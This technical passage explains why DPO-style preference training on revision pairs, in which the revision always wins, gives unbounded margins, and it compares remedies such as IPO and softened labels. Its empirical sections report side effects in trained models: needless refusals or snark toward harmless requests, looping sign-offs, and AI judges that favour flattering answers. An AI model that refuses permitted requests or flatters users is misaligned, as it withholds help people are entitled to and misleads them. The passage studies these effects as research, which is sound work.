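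If the revisions are group A and the drafts are group B, group A wins every comparison, so the condition fails. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the condition in graph form. Each comparison is an arrow from winner to loser, and every item must be reachable from every other by following arrows. No arrow leads from a draft to a revision. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because the draft still loses in each one. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses a sufficient condition for finite estimates. Both items in every compared pair must have beaten each other at least once, and the comparisons must link all the items together.

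Ford's condition applies when each item has its own score. A language model computes the score from features of the text, and the matching condition comes from logistic regression, a link Butler and Whelan explain. Estimates become infinite when some weighting of the features puts the winner ahead in every comparison, which statisticians call complete separation. A model whose only feature was the trait above would have a finite estimate, because 12% of pairs go the other way. But if revisers always deleted a certain phrase and never added it, the phrase would have a frequency of zero among revisions, and its log ratio would be minus infinity.

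A large language model has so many parameters that it can probably separate a few thousand revisions from their drafts, even if no single phrase does. The margins can then keep growing for as long as training continues, so their size after a long DPO run on revision pairs depends partly on when the developer stops. Butler and Whelan describe the same symptom in older software, where the fitting procedure converges slowly or not at all. When it reaches its limit on the number of steps, the usual reason is that some of the estimates don't exist.

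The classical fix is to add a penalty on extreme scores, and Cattelan cites a 2003 version by David Mease for sports rankings. The older method for training language models, which uses a separate reward model, has a similar safeguard. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that developers regularize the reward model, so it never fits the all-or-nothing labels completely and its rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

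### Fixed targets and softened labels

The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimization (IPO), which gives the margin a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \frac{m}{\beta} = \frac{\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

The quantity $h$ is the DPO reward margin before multiplication by $\beta$, so the target is equivalent to $m = 1/2$. Because the loss is a square, it rises again if the model overshoots the target. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one always wins, the ideal DPO model gives the winner 100% of the probability at any $\beta$. Under IPO, the winner's share depends on $\beta$. It is 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$, and it falls toward 50% as $\beta$ grows.

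IPO also reduces the overshoot on the trait that revision raises from 20% to 40% of texts. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5. The 32% of pairs with the trait only in the revision pull the score difference between texts with and without the trait toward 5, and the 12% with the trait only in the draft pull it toward −5. The least-squares solution is $5 \times (32 - 12)/44 \approx 2.3$, which puts the trait in about 71% of the ideal model's texts. This is well above the revisers' 40% but far below the 99.98% under DPO. A drawback is that IPO sets the same target for every pair, however much or little the edit improved the text.

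Another remedy keeps the DPO loss and softens the label. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse this version, which they credit to Eric Mitchell and which goes by the name of conservative DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the assumed chance that the label is wrong, a number between 0 and 0.5. The formula adds the missing dissenting votes by hand. The strength of the push on each pair is $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, which reaches zero at

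$$m = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

and pulls the margin back if it goes any higher. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the target is 0.85, the right answer for the revision that judges prefer 70% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is about 2.2. A blind re-comparison of a sample of pairs gives a reasonable estimate of $\varepsilon$, though it is an average, and the same softening will be too much for an obvious correction and too little for a doubtful one.

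Softened labels barely reduce the overshoot, however. In the trait example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the ratio of 32 to 12 becomes 30 to 14, and the score difference drops from 0.98 to 0.76. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal model still shows the trait 99.8% of the time. To lower that rate, a developer has to raise $\beta$ or change the loss.

Chowdhury and colleagues recommend a different correction, robust DPO, but it suits revision pairs poorly. Its push on each pair is $\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which never falls to zero. They designed it for data in which a known fraction of labels has been flipped at random. In such data, the flipped pairs push equally hard in the opposite direction, and the effects cancel on average. When every label favors the revision, nothing cancels, and the method raises the margins faster than plain DPO does.

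The two corrections are easy to confuse in practice. In an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used training library, developers turn on conservative DPO with a setting called "label_smoothing", which is 0 by default. In the current guide, *DPO Trainer*, the robust loss uses a setting of the same name. IPO is also available, but the default is the plain DPO loss, so a developer who loads revision pairs and changes nothing trains with no limit on the margin.

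Neither a fixed target nor softening is guaranteed to help. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. Training on clean labels scored 0.99. With the flipped labels, plain DPO scored 0.88, softened labels 0.83 and IPO 0.82, while robust DPO matched the clean result. But random flips make the labels disagree, so the best margin is already finite, at about 0.41 when 40% are flipped. The experiment therefore shows that both remedies can lower the score when labels already disagree, whereas the labels on revision pairs never disagree.

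### Training on translators' corrections

Berger and colleagues chose IPO for their post-edits because the preference between a post-edit and its draft is deterministic, so repeated passes through the data never show the model the opposite label. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 and trained Tower-Base, a multilingual model that had not yet been taught to follow instructions.

The researchers had 7,000 German and 9,290 Russian examples, but translators had left 448 of the German drafts (6.4%) and 5,263 of the Russian ones (56.7%) unchanged. When the two texts are identical, $h$ is zero whatever the model does, so it learns nothing from them through IPO. This leaves 6,552 usable German pairs and 4,027 Russian ones. The researchers kept the unedited examples in the training set because supervised fine-tuning can still use a good translation that needed no correction.

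They compared fine-tuning on the post-edits alone, IPO alone, and fine-tuning followed by IPO. The scores below are automatic ratings of translation quality from the version of XCOMET-XXL that doesn't use a reference translation. Higher is better. The last two columns show how often the model gave the post-edit a higher average probability per token than the draft, excluding pairs where the two were identical.

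| | Score, German | Score, Russian | Favours post-edit, German | Favours post-edit, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts in the dataset | 94.47 | 91.35 | – | – |
| Post-edits in the dataset | 97.01 | 93.78 | – | – |
| Tower-Base, untrained | 94.75 | 65.07 | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 97.01 | 93.55 | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| IPO alone | 97.18 | 72.90 | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 | 69.9% | 63.0% |

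In German, where the model could already translate, IPO alone did about as well as fine-tuning alone, but in Russian it failed. The untrained model often translated its instructions into Russian instead of the source sentence, and IPO did little to fix this. The log-ratio result suggests that IPO failed because the draft and the post-edit are both translations of the source sentence. Being a translation is therefore equally common on both sides and gets a score of zero. IPO could teach the model which of two translations to favour, but the pairs held no evidence that it should be translating at all.

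*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) points out that the DPO loss only measures how the model ranks the texts in the dataset, so it can improve while the model keeps writing something worse that appears in none of the pairs. Fine-tuning addresses this problem. When Berger and colleagues added the fine-tuning loss to the IPO loss, the Russian score rose from 72.90 to 93.73.

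Fine-tuning followed by IPO beat each method alone by a statistically significant margin in both languages. It also scored higher than the human post-edits used for training, whereas fine-tuning alone matched them in German, at 97.01, and fell slightly below them in Russian. The theory predicts this, since fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the revisions, while preference training with a small $\beta$ trains it to go past them in the direction the revisers were moving. That direction seems to have been a good one here. The match with the theory is loose, though, because the drafts came from other translation systems, not the model being trained.

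Adding IPO raised scores by about half a point in German and 0.85 in Russian, but no human judged the results. The researchers also used a smaller version of XCOMET to decide when to stop training, which may have inflated the scores slightly. On MetricX, a different automatic measure, fine-tuning followed by IPO also scored better than fine-tuning alone in both languages. In German, it scored practically the same as IPO alone.

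The models were still far from fitting the labels when training stopped. The post-edit was always labelled as preferred, but even on the German training pairs the best model gave it the higher probability in only 67.5% of cases. IPO's target was also far off. At $\beta = 0.1$ the gap between the two texts should grow by 5 in total log-probability. With IPO alone it grew by about 0.08 per token on the same pairs, so a sentence would need around 60 tokens to reach the target. If the software averages over tokens before applying the loss, as the older Hugging Face version does, the average gap per token would have to grow by 5, and the model came nowhere near that.

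This makes the study a weak test of whether IPO was needed. Berger and colleagues chose it on theoretical grounds and did not run plain DPO for comparison. In Russian, the IPO stage after fine-tuning stopped after only two passes through the data, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues list early stopping as one way to limit overfitting. In such a short run, DPO's margins might well have stayed modest too.

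## Habits of the reviser that the model picks up

A reviser who fixes one fault in a text usually changes other things too. For example, a model that rewrites a harmful answer may add a friendly sign-off or turn the paragraphs into a list. Preference training rewards whatever is more common among revisions than among drafts, so it can teach these habits along with the correction. Few researchers have tested this directly on revision pairs. Some of the evidence below comes from models that imitated revisions, and some from other preference pairs in which the label never varied.

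### What turned up in trained models

Hugging Face built an open recipe in which a small Mistral model revised its own harmful answers, and noticed that some revisions opened with a phrase like "sure, here is a revised response". First drafts would be unlikely to contain such a phrase, so it would almost always identify the chosen response. A model that learned it would announce a revision to users who had never seen a draft. The developers put sample revisions in the reviser's prompt to reduce the problem.

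The developers also made a version whose revisions refused harmful requests with sarcasm, in the style of xAI's chatbot Grok. They wanted some snark, but the reviser also used it on harmless requests. Its reply to "Hispanic Word of the Day" called the user "just a language bot". With a well-known jailbreak prompt, the model avoided harmful content on 9 of 10 requests after fine-tuning and DPO, compared with 7 of 10 after fine-tuning alone. The developers still recommended the version without DPO, because they found the DPO version "a bit too over-trained and snarky". This result fits the overshoot that theory predicts, but nobody counted the snarky replies, and the jailbreak test had only ten requests.

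*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated Anthropic's constitutional method with Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 of its own revisions and using 5,000 pairs of new answers, judged by GPT-4o, for DPO. Attacks succeeded on 42% of a set of harmful prompts, down from 71% for a baseline model. But some answers now ended in a loop of thanking the user and wishing them a great day.

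Zhang found repeated emojis in many of the revisions in the training data. Zhang's explanation is that the small model learned the repetition and extended it to whole sentences. If so, the model learned the habit by imitation, since the revisions were used only as fine-tuning targets and never as the chosen side of a pair. DPO may have made the repetition worse, but Zhang describes the repeated sentences only in the final model, doesn't report how often they occurred, and trained no comparison model on revisions without the repeated emojis.

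In a follow-up project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang had GPT-4o-mini remove repeated sign-offs and emojis from the revisions, and later from the DPO responses, without changing whether a response was a refusal. Training ran smoothly, and Zhang calls the result "collapse-free". But the report includes only training curves, which don't show how the model's answers end. Zhang had written a test that counts answers whose ending repeats an earlier part of the same answer, but had not yet run it on the new models.

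Refusals are harder to classify, because a constitutional reviser is supposed to add them. The side effect would be refusing harmless requests or answering them badly. In Zhang's original study, the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation marked out of 10, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Zhang suggests that the model was declining toxic questions. But most MT-Bench questions are ordinary ones on topics such as writing, maths and coding, and the score fell by 1.0 on the second turn but only 0.2 on the first. Needless refusals or looping endings seem likelier causes, but the study doesn't separate them.

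The best-controlled evidence comes from pairs in which neither text is an edit of the other. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) took answers to about 60,000 prompts from two models and always labelled the answer from the stronger one, Gemma 2 9B, as chosen, so the label was as predictable as in a revision pair. After DPO on these pairs, Llama 2 7B used more emojis, bold text and bullet points. In their token counts, several formatting tokens had become more frequent in the model's answers and were also more frequent in the chosen texts than in the rejected ones. One token they class as an emoji has the code 0A, which is a line break, so the evidence is stronger for formatting than for emojis.

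Huang and Goyal then kept the same pairs but let a reward model choose each winner. Gemma's answer still won about 70% of the time, so roughly 30% of the labels changed. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.4% before training, 11.5% after training on the reward model's labels, and 9.0% after training on the original labels. They also had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between answers from before and after training. With the reward model's labels, 28.7% of these differences were improvements in something relevant, such as correctness or helpfulness, compared with 18.8% with the original labels.

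Because the texts were identical, the labels must account for the gap. But the judged labels were less uniform and probably also more accurate, and we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. Revision pairs from careful editors have fewer wrong labels, so they may do less harm.

In a second experiment in the same paper, training lowered the model's accuracy, and wrong labels are unlikely to explain the drop. The chosen texts were human solutions to GSM8K maths problems, and the rejected texts were Llama 2's own attempts. The model solved only 24% of test problems before training, so the human solution must usually have been the better one. After five passes of DPO, it solved 18%. It wrote more digits, which were also more common in the human solutions, and produced repetitive, meaningless calculations. It had copied the look of the solutions without learning the reasoning, though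 such a long run may also have damaged it in other ways.

Not every reviser leaves such consistent marks. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) bases its conclusion on human-written documents that three models edited using 31 different prompts. A revision dataset often has a single reviser and a few fixed instructions, so the reviser's marks are probably more uniform.

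### Professional writers as revisers

Human editors also have habits, and some of these are why people hire them. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu hired 18 writers trained in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Of their 8,035 edits, 74% replaced text, 18% deleted it and 8% added to it. The writers often removed stock phrases. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the AI paragraphs, and the writers edited phrases built like "a mix of pride and" about 54% of the time.

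Individual styles differed. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made about 6. Using many editors reduces the influence of one person's quirks, but not of the tastes they all share.

The researchers then ran a blind test in which twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each paragraph (unedited, edited by a writer, and edited by a model) in shuffled order. Across 600 rankings, the writer-edited version came first 65% of the time and the unedited version came last 60% of the time. These rankings are far stronger evidence for the label "edited is better" than an editor's good intentions are. However, the judges had also edited paragraphs for the project, using the same list of seven faults. They never ranked a paragraph they had worked on, but they may have shared tastes that ordinary readers don't have.

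In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) studied what a model learns from such edits. They trained reward models on 1,000 paragraphs from an enlarged version of the corpus, with the edited text labelled as better. They then tested the models on judgements of writing quality from several sources and compared them with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. The table shows how often each system agreed with the human judgement, where guessing would score 50%.

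| Texts compared | ModernBERT, trained on edits | Llama 3.1 70B, trained on edits | Pangram detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human against AI | 99.5% | 88.1% | 100.0% |
| Versions of held-out paragraphs from the editing project | 71.2% | 71.7% | 56.5% |
| Human against human | 67.0% | 35.6% | 47.3% |
| AI against AI, with crowd votes | 46.8% | 47.7% | 48.4% |

A reward model can do very well on the top row just by recognizing AI prose, as the detector does. The human-against-human row is more informative because it compares passages by award-winning authors with imitations by writing students, and AI wrote neither. ModernBERT, a fairly small model, scored 67% on 300 such pairs, well above chance, so it had evidently also learned something about good writing.

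Llama was trained on the same edits and scored below chance on those pairs. The edits may not be the cause, since a general-purpose reward model that wasn't trained on them scored 34%. But the result shows that different models can learn different things from the same revision pairs. We can conclude little from the crowd votes, because even the best system tested, OpenAI's o3, agreed with them only 59.6% of the time.

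The researchers also had a model write 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts. They scored the drafts and edits with a reward model trained on the edit pairs and the writers' quality scores, and discarded edits that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, the top-scoring edit and a random edit from those that remained. On average, they ranked the draft 2.26, the random edit 2.09 and the top-scoring edit 1.58, where 1 is best.

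Both edits came from the same reviser and carried its habits, but the writers ranked the random edit only slightly above the draft. The habits alone can't explain most of the top edit's advantage, so the reward model must have picked up on differences between edits that the writers also cared about.

### Rewriting the rewrite

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the idea of comparing two texts from the same reviser into a method for measuring how much a reward model responds to one attribute of a text, such as its length or sentiment. Comparing ordinary texts with and without the attribute is misleading, because the texts differ in other ways. Having a language model rewrite each text to change only that attribute is better, but rewriters usually change other things too. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typos even when told to change nothing else.

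RATE deals with this by rewriting twice:

1. Take a response and note whether it has the attribute.
2. Have a language model rewrite it so that the attribute is reversed and nothing else changes.
3. Have the same model rewrite the result to restore the attribute to its original state.
4. Score the two rewritten texts and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
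5. Average the differences over many responses.

Comparing two rewrites, instead of a rewrite and the original, helps separate an attribute's effect on reward from the effect of the reviser's other changes. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review started with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its reward. Reber and colleagues added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite to start with a vowel again. This version began "It was great", had no typos, and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero. As the researchers added more typos, the error from using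 a single rewrite grew, while the error from using two stayed close to zero.

The method carries over to revision pairs. Suppose that the draft lacks some quality, the revision adds it, and a third text, the reversal, is the reviser's attempt to take it out again. Let $\tau$ be the reward for the quality itself, and let $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the rewards for everything else about the draft, the revision and the reversal. Then

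$$R(\text{revision}) - R(\text{draft}) = \tau + (u_1 - u_0),$$

$$R(\text{revision}) - R(\text{reversal}) = \tau + (u_1 - u_2).$$

The first difference mixes the quality with the reviser's habits. In the second, the reviser has rewritten both texts, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ should be equal on average and only $\tau$ remains. Subtracting the draft's reward from the reversal's gives $u_2 - u_0$, the reward for the habits alone. A developer could run this check on a DPO model by using its score $\hat r$ as the reward.

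The proof that RATE works makes two assumptions. First, rewards add up, so a closing line, for example, adds the same reward whether or not the answer is a refusal. Second, the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Correcting typos meets this condition because GPT-4o does it in both directions.

RATE often won't separate the effect of hedging from the effect of safety. A reviser who makes a harmful answer safe may add warnings, then remove them when making the answer harmful again. The warnings would appear in the revision but not in the reversal, so RATE's estimate of the reward for safety would include the reward for warnings. To measure hedging separately, a developer would have to make it the attribute being revised, with instructions to add or remove warnings without changing the substance of the answer.

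No objective test shows whether RATE's rewrites changed the right thing, so someone has to read a sample. RATE also measures what a reward model rewards, which may differ from how a language model trained on those rewards behaves.

### Habits that readers share

A reviser's habit can be useful for a model to learn. A writer who always cuts "a sense of unease" may be improving the text each time, and the model can learn to avoid the phrase. Such habits also appear in other kinds of preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset that many reward models train on, and found that when only one response used a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. The apparent preference for longer text may come partly from poor measurement, however. Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with RATE than by comparing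 ordinary texts.

A habit is worth learning if readers like it when the rest of the text stays the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with 100 pairs, made using RATE, for each of five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o had rewritten both texts in each pair, but one showed far more of the trait. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority view with the scores of four reward models.

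The reward models favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs. People liked lists nearly as much, and their choices differed from the models' only about 15% of the time. A reviser who turns paragraphs into lists is therefore probably teaching the model something that readers want, at least for the short questions in this study. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's on more than half the pairs. If a reviser tends to add technical terms, a model trained on the revisions may come to sound more expert without being more useful. These pairs exaggerated each trait, though, and people might not mind smaller amounts.

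AI judges are a poor substitute for people in this test. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried three, which favoured the more flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. If an AI reviser tends to flatter users, an AI judge may favour its revisions for that flattery even when they aren't labelled as revisions.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o exaggerate a trait in responses already labelled as rejected, then trained the models on the new pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists because the training penalized something people had liked.

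These new pairs have the same weakness as revision pairs, but in reverse. GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected text, so a reward model could lower its loss by penalizing any sign of GPT-4o's rewriting, whether or not the trait was present. Scores on RewardBench barely changed, so this did no obvious damage. Rewriting the chosen text with GPT-4o as well would remove the clue, provided that the rewriting has the same side effects on both texts.

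## When the revision depends on the draft

In the earlier example of a trait that revision raised from 20% to 40% of texts, the score of 0.98 came from treating the revision and the draft as unrelated. Real revisers start from the draft and keep most of it. Suppose a reviser adds the trait to a quarter of the drafts that lack it and never removes it. A quarter of 80% is 20%, so the trait still appears in 20% of drafts and 40% of revisions, but the pairs divide up differently:

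| | Draft has the trait | Draft lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Revision has the trait | 20% | 20% |
| Revision lacks it | 0% | 60% |

Only the 20% of pairs in which the reviser added the trait carry information about it, and the text with the trait is preferred in all of them. The independent case also had 12% of pairs in which the text without the trait was preferred. Without those pairs, no finite reward for the trait is optimal, so the ideal model uses the trait in every text whatever the value of $\beta$.

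Many patterns of editing produce the same rise from 20% to 40%, and each teaches a different score:

| Drafts with the trait that lose it | Drafts without it that gain it | Pairs won by the text with the trait, against pairs lost | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 20 to 0 | no limit |
| 10% | 27.5% | 22 to 2 | 2.40 |
| 60% | 40% | 32 to 12 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 50% | 40 to 20 | 0.69 |

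The 60% row matches the independent case. Edits in the less common direction limit the score, and a consistent reviser makes few of them, so it can teach a far larger reward than an erratic one, even though both produce revisions that contain the trait equally often. Developers can check for this by counting, for example, how many edits add a list and how many remove one.

### When a Bradley–Terry model fits

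Pukdee and colleagues give the exact condition for data to fit a Bradley–Terry model. Fix a prompt, and let $P(A, B)$ be the probability that a pair has text A as chosen and text B as rejected. The model fits if and only if some function $h$, positive for every text, satisfies

$$\frac{P(A,B)}{P(B,A)} = \frac{h(A)}{h(B)}$$

for every two texts that occur together. The score of a text is then $\log h$. Independence guarantees this, with $h$ equal to the frequency ratio $p_w/p_l$ from earlier.

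But data can fit the Bradley–Terry model even when the chosen and rejected texts aren't independent. Pukdee and colleagues prove that whenever data fit the model, another dataset in which the two texts are independent has the same preference probabilities. They therefore warn only that editing a rejected text to make the chosen one suggests Bradley–Terry may be the wrong model, since the dependence alone doesn't prove it.

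For revision pairs, $P(A,B) = \pi(B)\,q(A \mid B)$, where $\pi(B)$ is the probability that the model writes draft B and $q(A \mid B)$ is the probability that the reviser turns it into A. If the reviser sometimes turns B into A but never A into B, then $P(B,A)$ is zero and no positive $h$ exists.

With edits in both directions, the condition can still fail, and it takes three texts to see how. Write the condition for A and B, for B and C, and for C and A, and multiply the three equations. Every $h$ cancels. So do the draft probabilities, because each text serves as the draft once on either side. What remains involves only the reviser:

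$$q(B \mid A)\,q(C \mid B)\,q(A \mid C) = q(C \mid A)\,q(B \mid C)\,q(A \mid B).$$

Going from A to B to C and back to A must be exactly as likely as going round the cycle in the other direction. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces this rule to a 1955 paper by Good and notes that Luce and Suppes later called it the product rule. *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* (2024) gives a version for counts, which can be applied directly to a table of wins.

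A reviser with consistent tastes can break the rule. Let A be a bare answer, B the same answer with a reason, and C the answer with a reason and an example. For any two of these, the reviser changes the plainer text into the fuller one 20% of the time and does the reverse 10% of the time. The reviser therefore prefers C to B and B to A, but the product of the rates is $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.004$ going from A to B to C and back to A, and $0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.002$ going the other way. If the model writes the three drafts equally often, each fuller text beats each plainer one by 2 to 1. But under a Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so C would have to beat A by 4 to 1.

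In such cases training finds the closest approximation. Let $\omega(A,B)$ be the true probability that A is the revision when A and B occur together. Pukdee and colleagues show that the usual loss equals

$$\text{constant} + Z\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(A,B)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(A)-r(B))\big)\Big],$$

where $Z$ is another constant, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how badly the model's probability predicts the true one. The average gives more weight to pairs that occur more often. For the three answers above, the best scores are about 0.47 apart. The fitted model has B beating A, and C beating B, 62% of the time, and C beating A 72% of the time, when the true figure is 67% for all three. The order is right and the strengths are wrong.

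Pukdee and colleagues tested this with artificial data on 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, without changing their closest Bradley–Terry approximation. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about as close to their target as those learned from the original data. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the original data. More comparisons can't remove the part of that error that comes from the model's form.

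When some edits only ever go one way, there may be no finite closest approximation either.

### Assuming that edits balance

Misra and colleagues nevertheless derive a Bradley–Terry model from user edits. To do so they make an assumption about users, which they call the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}.$$

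Here $c(x,y)$ is the average amount of editing users make to response $y$, and $\pi^*$ is the model that best balances keeping that editing low against staying close to the reference model. The equation means that users change $y$ into $y'$ more often than the reverse, in exact proportion to how much more likely $y'$ is than $y$ under $\pi^*$.

The derivation takes two steps. A pair made up of $y$ and $y'$ can arise because the model wrote $y$ and the user changed it to $y'$, or the other way round. The probability that $y'$ is the edited version is therefore

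$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,q(y \mid y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\pi^*(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\pi^*(y') + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,\pi^*(y)},$$

leaving out the prompt for brevity. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ cancels the reference probabilities and leaves $\sigma\big((c(y) - c(y'))/\beta\big)$. This is a Bradley–Terry model in which a text scores higher the less users edit it.

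The derivation doesn't contradict Pukdee and colleagues, because the balance equation satisfies their condition with $h = \pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The kind of dependence that Misra and colleagues assume is therefore harmless. The same equation appears in the theory of Markov chains, where each step depends only on the current state. If users edit one text over and over and the balance equation holds, the resulting chain is reversible, which means that in the long run it goes from $y$ to $y'$ as often as it goes back. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) connects Bradley–Terry comparisons to reversible chains. *Multialternative Neural Decision Processes* (2020) proves that, when every state can lead to every other, a chain is reversible exactly when it obeys the rule for cycles of three.

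A reviser who only improves texts can't satisfy the equation. If users turn $y$ into $y'$ but never $y'$ into $y$, the left side is infinite, and the ideal model would have to give $y$ a probability of zero. But the formula for $\pi^*$ gives a positive probability to anything the reference model can write. In the translation example, the equation holds only if translators who see the correct "Verräter" sometimes change it back to "Turncoat".

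Misra and colleagues also assume that users have at least some minimum chance, $\gamma$, of turning any response into the best one. Together with the balance equation, this means that users who receive the best response must sometimes change it into each of the others, including the worst. These chances can be tiny, and the Bradley–Terry model always gives the worse response some chance of being preferred, but a tiny chance of reversal also produces a very large margin.

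In the paper's only example of a user who meets both assumptions, the user picks the replacement text without looking at the draft. With ten possible responses and $\gamma = 0.5$, the user ends up with the best response 55% of the time and with each of the others 5% of the time. Even a user who starts with the best response replaces it with a worse one 45% of the time. Because the edit is independent of the draft, the example doesn't show how the equation could hold for someone who corrects the draft.

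The assumption is more believable for a large group of users with different tastes. Some add emojis to an email and others remove them, so edits go both ways even if each person is consistent. The odds for each pair of texts are then finite, but the products around a cycle may still not match. The assumption fits poorly for a translator fixing errors or a model following one written principle, because nearly all the edits that matter go one way.

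### What Misra and colleagues can guarantee

Under these assumptions, Misra and colleagues first prove that editing brings the model's texts closer to the ideal:

$$D(\text{edited texts}, \pi^*) \le (1-\gamma)\,D(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi^*).$$

The distance $D$ is 0 when two models give every text the same probability and 1 when they can never produce the same text. At most a tenth of the original distance remains if users produce the best response at least 90% of the time, but as much as nine tenths may remain if they produce it only 10% of the time.

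Supervised fine-tuning on the edits can't do better than the edits. With a number of examples $n$ of order $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, the guarantee is

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi_{\text{SFT}}) \le \varepsilon + O\big((1-\gamma)\,D(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi^*)\big).$$

SubOpt is how far the model's expected editing cost, plus its penalty for drifting from the reference model, is above the lowest achievable total. $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. More data shrinks $\varepsilon$ but doesn't change the other term, because that term comes from users who stop editing before the text is as good as it could be.

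The guarantee for DPO has no such leftover term. Leaving out constants, it is

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{if}\quad n \gtrsim \frac{C^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{s^2\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number $C$ measures coverage, and it is large if the training pairs give little information about the texts that the trained model will write. $s$ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest margin that the theory allows. The slope is 0.25 at a margin of 0 but only 0.0066 at a margin of 5, which multiplies the required data by about 1,400. If margins can grow without limit, as they do when edits go only one way, the slope falls to zero and the theory guarantees nothing. Misra and colleagues avoid this by assuming a limit on how far any candidate model's probabilities can move from the reference.

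The published proof also has a gap. At one step it treats the edited pairs as having the same distribution as pairs made from a draft and an independent draw from the ideal model. Given the balance equation, this is true only if the user's edit is an independent draw from the ideal model. The proof therefore covers the unusual user from the example but not users whose edits depend on the draft. Restating the coverage assumption in terms of the actual pairs would probably close the gap, but the data would then have to meet a stricter condition, because a draft and a light edit of it cover few of the comparisons that two separate texts would.

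The paper describes two other methods that learn from users' edits and avoid some of these problems. The first trains a model to predict how much editing a response will need, then uses reinforcement learning to reduce that amount. Its guarantee doesn't need the balance equation, but Misra and colleagues didn't test it because it is hard to implement. The second repeats fine-tuning in rounds, with users editing the latest model's responses each time. Apart from sampling error, each round removes at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the remaining distance. At $\gamma = 0.1$, about 22 rounds would leave a tenth of the original distance, so weak edits are enough if users keep editing new responses.

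### Strong and weak users

Misra and colleagues tested the methods on two writing tasks, summaries and emails, from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024). Each task uses articles from four sources, and each source has its own list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The model that writes the response, Llama 3.1 8B, receives neither the list nor the name of the source. A larger model, Qwen 3 32B, simulates the user and edits the response to fit the list.

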